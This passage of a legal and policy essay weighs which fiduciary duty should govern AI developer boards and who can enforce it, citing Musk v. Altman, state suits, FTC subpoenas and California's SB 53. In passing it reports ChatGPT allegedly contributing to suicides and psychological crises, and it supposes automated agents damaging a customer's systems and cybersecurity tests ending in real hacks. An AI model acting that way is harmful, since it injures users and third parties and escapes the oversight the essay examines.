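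Many shareholders also own shares in airlines, hotels and shops, which a pandemic would ruin as well. But in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), as Cook quotes it, a Delaware court described directors' duty as one to shareholders in "the specific firm that the directors serve", so the board would not have to protect those other investments.

A board with a duty to users, who here are the patients, asks whether the model works for them, whether they understand its errors and whether they can refuse it. Waiting to release the model would lead to 600 patient deaths. It would also prevent 750 pandemic deaths on average, but only one in 800 of the world's people is a patient. If the disease killed patients at the same rate as everyone else, fewer than one of those 750 deaths would be a patient's. A board loyal only to users would therefore release the model.

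Like the beneficiaries of a private trust, the patients could consent to a risk to themselves, such as a wrong diagnosis, but they could not accept the risk of a pandemic for their neighbours. Anthropic makes the related point that customers can negotiate over the costs and benefits of what they buy, whereas the general public has no contract through which to object. Fiduciary law does take some account of outsiders. *The Morality of Fiduciary Law* (Miller, 2021) counts the interests of third parties and the public among those that shape its rules. A lawyer, for example, may not lie to a court even if it would help her client. But someone has to write such a limit, and a general duty to users would not include one covering pandemics.

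Under a PBC's duty to balance, directors have to consider the $300 million, the 600 patients and the 750 people elsewhere, but the statute does not specify how to weigh them. A disinterested board that had studied all three could probably choose either course and stay within the safe harbour. A reviewer can usefully ask what the directors knew about each interest and why they gave one priority, but can hardly call the decision unlawful.

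Under a duty to humanity, the board disregards the lost profit unless that profit would serve the mission in some other way. It therefore compares 600 lives with 750 and decides to wait.

| Duty | What the board must ask | Answer on these figures |
|---|---|---|
| To shareholders | Which choice makes this company worth more in the long run, within the law? | Release: waiting costs $300 million and saves $3.75 million |
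| To users | Does the model benefit the patients, and do they understand and accept its risks? | Release: waiting costs 600 patients' lives and saves fewer than one on average |
| To a balance of interests | Are we informed about all three interests, and why does one prevail? | Either, with reasons |
| To humanity | Which choice leaves people as a whole better off? | Wait: 750 lives against 600 |

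The duties to the two defined groups are the easiest to apply, but both lead to the choice that is worse for everyone else, so a clearer duty is not necessarily a better one. The duty to humanity covers the largest harm, but what it requires depends on figures and choices that the word "humanity" does not specify.

### Where "humanity" gives no answer

The board's answer changes if the testers' estimate is slightly wrong. Waiting and releasing lead to the same number of expected deaths if the pandemic risk is 1 in 125,000. If the true risk is 1 in 200,000, waiting prevents an average of 375 deaths but leads to 600 others, so the board should release the model. No test can reliably distinguish between these probabilities. A chief executive who wanted to release the model could therefore argue for the lower estimate while accepting that the board's duty was to humanity.

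Even if the estimates were perfect, the 600 deaths would be nearly certain, while the 750 lives saved would be only an average. The families of the 600 might one day learn that a treatment had been ready. In more than 99,999 cases out of 100,000, no pandemic would have happened anyway, and the delay would have saved nobody. People could sincerely claim to serve humanity and still disagree about how a board should weigh the two. Some think it should simply compare the averages. Others would give extra weight to avoiding a disaster from which the world might not recover, or would refuse to sacrifice identifiable patients to a remote possibility.

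Future people make a still larger difference. Suppose the danger were a 1 in 100 million chance of human extinction. That is an average of 80 deaths among the eight billion people alive today, and waiting would prevent 60 of them. This is fewer than the 600 patients, so the board should release the model. But if extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, the average loss is about 10,000 lives, and waiting saves about 7,500. The decision then depends on whether people who do not yet exist count as much as patients who do. Anthropic's purpose refers to the "long-term benefit of humanity", which suggests that future people count for something but does not specify how much. The trustee who had to be fair to a widow and her children faced a smaller version of this problem, but she knew that the children existed and when they were likely to inherit.

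Interests can also conflict between countries. The hospitals that can afford the model may be mostly in rich countries, while a pandemic might kill more people where hospitals are scarce. Adding up lives treats everyone equally, but it does not show that it is acceptable to put people at risk for the benefit of patients in another country when they get nothing in return. Fairness to each person, which Criddle and Fox-Decent emphasise, might require the developer to share the benefits or obtain some form of agreement first. An American director might argue that delay would help a less careful developer in another country. A director there could make the same argument about the United States, and both could describe their own country's lead as good for humanity.

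A board cannot resolve these disagreements by studying the model more closely, but before a particular release is at stake, it could state in writing whether future people count, how much extra weight it gives to irreversible harm, and whether it will accept risks to people who cannot benefit. A PBC could publish these answers among the standards in its periodic statement. Directors who later chose the lower estimate or forgot about future generations would then have to explain the change. The board would still have made a contestable choice on behalf of people who did not elect it, but they could at least see what it had chosen.

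In some trust cases, courts also appoint a guardian to argue for children not yet born. A safety committee could similarly appoint someone, whom management neither chose nor pays, to argue for people who aren't present. In the medical example, that person might have asked why the plan offered only release or delay, when the developer could have given the model to a few closely supervised hospitals while it finished the safeguards.

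## Who can enforce the duty

A person appointed to speak for the absent can argue before a safety committee, but if the directors ignore her, someone has to be able to take them to court. Courts usually grant standing, the legal right to bring a claim, to people who are owed a duty or whom a statute authorises to sue. If directors owe a duty to the whole public, one member of the public seldom has standing to enforce it, because her interest is the same as everyone else's.

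Families have sued OpenAI over suicides and psychological crises that they blame on ChatGPT (TheWrap, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). These suits come after the harm and concern the product, not whether directors reviewed a decision. A coalition of advocacy groups makes a broader accusation, that Anthropic and other developers are knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The groups will probably have to persuade a judge that a danger they share with everyone gives them a claim of their own.

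### From pension members to attorneys general

Pension law has the simplest rule. ERISA lets a plan's members and the US Secretary of Labor sue fiduciaries who neglect their duties. Members don't need a minimum stake, so the employees who challenged Edison's overpriced funds only had to belong to the plan.

A charity has no members of this kind, so the state's attorney general acts for the public. Until 1964, nobody else in California could enforce a charitable trust. That year, the state's supreme court held in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" could also sue, partly because relying on one public official had practical drawbacks. The court still wanted to protect charities from harassing suits by the general public.

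Donors later gained more power to enforce the terms of their gifts. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue UCLA's foundation for failing to fill a medical professorship according to the terms of the gift. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a leading legal treatise, now lists the person who set up a charitable trust among those who may enforce it.

| Duty | Who can go to court | Main limit |
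|---|---|---|
| Pension fiduciaries' duty under ERISA | Plan members, other fiduciaries, the Secretary of Labor | Generally six years at most |
| A charity's purpose, in California | The attorney general, trustees, donors and others with a special interest | The general public is excluded |
| A PBC's duty to balance interests | Shareholders | 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
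| Anthropic's trust agreement | Trustees, the company, the founders' entity and large outside shareholders | Outsiders need 10% of a defined class of votes |
| Honest and fair treatment of consumers | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | They must show a deceptive or unfair practice |

### $2 million or $200 billion

The 2% rule in the table comes from section 367 of Delaware's corporation law. Several shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it. Anthropic's share price on its first day of trading valued the company at around $2 trillion, according to Moran. Two per cent of that is $40 billion, so the lower threshold, $2 million, applies instead. At the opening price of $111.50, a shareholder would need about 18,000 shares, which a small investment fund could afford.

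OpenAI's shares are not listed, so its shareholders need the full 2%. In May, CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gave the company's valuation as $852 billion, so a 2% stake was worth about $17 billion. If OpenAI went public, the threshold would fall to $2 million.

The agreement that governs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is far harder for outside shareholders to enforce. Sharma reports that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" for a year, and must keep that much until the case ends. The calculation excludes shares that trustees own and the founders' Class F share. If all the other shares counted equally, 10% would cost about $200 billion, 100,000 times the $2 million threshold. The real figure is probably lower, because the Class N shares held by Anthropic's business partners normally carry no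 vote.

Even so, very few groups could reach 10%. Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its public offering, about 5% of the company (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). All the buyers together would fall short unless nearly half the company's shares turned out not to count, and they would not complete a year of ownership until November 2027. The seven co-founders' own Class A shares, as listed by Financial Express, come to about 9%.

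The founders do not need 10% to enforce the agreement, because the entity that holds their Class F share has its own right to do so. The trustees and the company also have this right. If the trustees stopped reading Risk Reports, managers, who include several of the founders, might be content to leave them alone. Enforcement would then fall to the other trustees, who might all have neglected the same reports.

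There is a good argument for a high threshold, however, because making it easier for shareholders to sue does not necessarily help the people at risk. Shareholders often benefit financially from an early release, so an investor who sues the trustees may well be complaining that they were too cautious. A fund could also use the $2 million rule to argue either that directors had ignored the public or that they had ignored shareholders' returns when they delayed a model.

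Listing a company on a stock exchange may help the public more by producing information. In an Associated Press article republished by Boston 25 News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said many people will question a public company, and it will answer partly to keep investors' trust.

### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in 2024, claiming the company had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a money-making business. OpenAI (2025) argued in a motion that he had no standing to enforce such a trust, and that no trust existed.

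Experts disagreed about the second point. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit company.

In her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers followed *Holt* and the later cases on donors, and concluded that someone who gives money for a specific charitable purpose has standing to sue to enforce it. Musk had given much of his money through intermediaries, but that did not deprive him of standing (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). She left for trial the question of whether he had attached a specific purpose to his gifts.

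Musk lost on a different ground. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* puts the time limits at three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. The jury found that he had known of the conduct in question as early as 2021, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). He announced that he would appeal.

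The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Its ruling on standing favours donors, but it is one federal trial judge's reading of California law, and other courts do not have to follow it. The ruling also helps few people, because OpenAI now raises its money mainly from investors, and a resident who fears a cyberattack has not donated to OpenAI.

A plaintiff with selfish motives can force a company to answer questions that it would not answer voluntarily. OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's suit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk did own a rival developer, xAI. But the case produced Zico Kolter's testimony about two requested delays, which is still the best evidence of what OpenAI's safety committee does. *OpenAI Report Card* says that documents from the case also revealed dealings between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders held stakes.

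### What public officials have done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack by early September 2026, and he sued OpenAI on 16 November. Unlike any private critic of the company, Bonta could sue without proving he was a donor or buying shares, and he already had OpenAI's written safety commitments from the 2025 restructuring.

No charity controls Anthropic, so an attorney general would have to rely on other laws, most obviously consumer protection. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under such laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Most of their allegations concern harm to children and vulnerable adults who use ChatGPT. But the states also say that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested the product adequately, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. OpenAI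 replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them.

Arkansas has asked for the most. TheWrap reports that the state wants a court to restrict OpenAI's advanced testing and its work on self-improving models until the company adds safeguards. If a judge agreed, the state would have used a consumer law to obtain the kind of pause that a safety committee is supposed to order.

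The FTC, which enforces federal consumer law, has also begun to investigate. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also intends to question senior executives under oath. Two weeks earlier, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, and the demands do not show that it has.

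Public enforcement can also fail, because officials choose their cases and may lack staff, prefer a more popular cause or lose interest after an election. If a regulator does nothing, a pension member can still sue, but members of the public usually cannot.

### When a broken promise is deception

A company can break a voluntary promise without deceiving anyone. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Suppose a developer advertises that it tests every model for hacking ability before release but skipped the test on the model it is selling. The advertisement makes a false statement of fact, and a hospital might well have bought the model because of it.

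OpenAI's promise to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year is harder to enforce. If nobody carried out the review due in April 2026, the company broke the promise. But few people subscribe to ChatGPT because of a review date, so the FTC might struggle to show that the promise mattered to subscribers. The case would be stronger if OpenAI had cited the yearly review to reassure business customers after the date had passed. Anthropic's statement that it would "strongly consider" a pause is even harder to enforce, because managers can consider a pause and decide against it without breaking their word.

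The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has not broken a promise. It has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect customers' data. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in real hacks. That approach might apply to a careless developer that had made no promises.

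California has gone further than consumer law by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. SB 53, as passed in 2025, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, though only the attorney general can seek them. Not For Private Gain points out that the law may have led OpenAI to promise less. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote partly to comply with SB 53, makes weaker commitments than its older Preparedness Framework. It says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside testers, where the older framework commits the company to working with them, and it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but any lawyer would advise a client to promise less once breaking a promise carries a penalty. A law can prevent this by setting a minimum that every framework must contain.

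### Wider standing, a public guardian or published findings

Some reformers would let more people sue. *Holt* gives them a precedent, because California's court saw no reason to bar private plaintiffs from supplementing the attorney general. A legislature could give standing to an organisation with a record of work on AI safety, or to a company whose systems a model had attacked. Either would know more about the subject than a typical shareholder and would gain less from an early release.

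Opponents expect opportunistic suits, and Musk's suit is an awkward example for reformers. A competitor could use a safety claim to delay a launch or obtain confidential documents, and a law firm could sue after every incident, hoping for a settlement. Companies would then write less down. If any advocacy group could demand board minutes, a director who had doubts about a test might raise them by phone, and the next reviewer would never learn of them.

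A public guardian would avoid some of this. She could be an official with access to the board's records and a right to go to court, but no right to damages. Because she could not win money, she would have little reason to bring a weak case. Directors could also write candidly if the law kept their notes out of other people's lawsuits. Much would depend on who appointed her, since a governor who wanted to attract developers to his state could choose someone who would never sue.

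Courts would have trouble with technical questions whoever brought the case. In the example of the medical model, the right decision depended on whether the chance of a pandemic was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 200,000. If two experts defended different figures, a judge would have no sound way to choose between them. Delaware's courts avoid such questions in oversight cases by asking whether directors had a reporting system and responded to warnings. A guardian should bring similar claims, such as a claim that the committee never received the test results.

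A board can publish its findings without anyone having to sue. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to report what its safety committee did and knew, and to release the resolution that defines the committee's authority. Neither disclosure would require the company to publish instructions for an attack. Published findings can mislead if managers write them, but attorneys general, customers and employees could compare them with what they know.

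### Why a missed date is easier to prove

Suppose a board let 500 automated agents edit the company's code, and one of them damaged a customer's systems. To prove that the directors judged badly, an attorney general would have to reconstruct what they knew, hire experts and overcome the courts' reluctance to second-guess a board. If the company's rules also required a review by 31 March and the board held none, she could prove that breach with only the rules and the minutes. The judge could order the directors to hold the review within 30 days without deciding whether the agents were safe.

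Regular review dates also help plaintiffs meet the time limits for suing. Musk lost because he sued too late over a change that had begun years before. Edison's employees could still challenge funds chosen long ago because the duty to monitor them continued, and each failure to do so could support a new claim. If a developer has a binding duty to review a decision every quarter, a plaintiff who misses the deadline to sue over one failure may still be able to sue over the next.

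OpenAI's obligations vary in how easily an outsider could enforce them. Anyone could have seen whether OpenAI met the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. If OpenAI skipped the yearly framework review, an outsider would struggle to prove it, because OpenAI did not have to publish the result. Its annual report must be public but has no exact due date, so OpenAI could deny that the report is late.

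A review schedule is little protection if directors meet on time and approve everything. It works better when permission expires unless the board renews it. If permission to run the 500 agents ended on 31 March, an engineer who saw them still working on 1 April could report it without judging whether they were dangerous.
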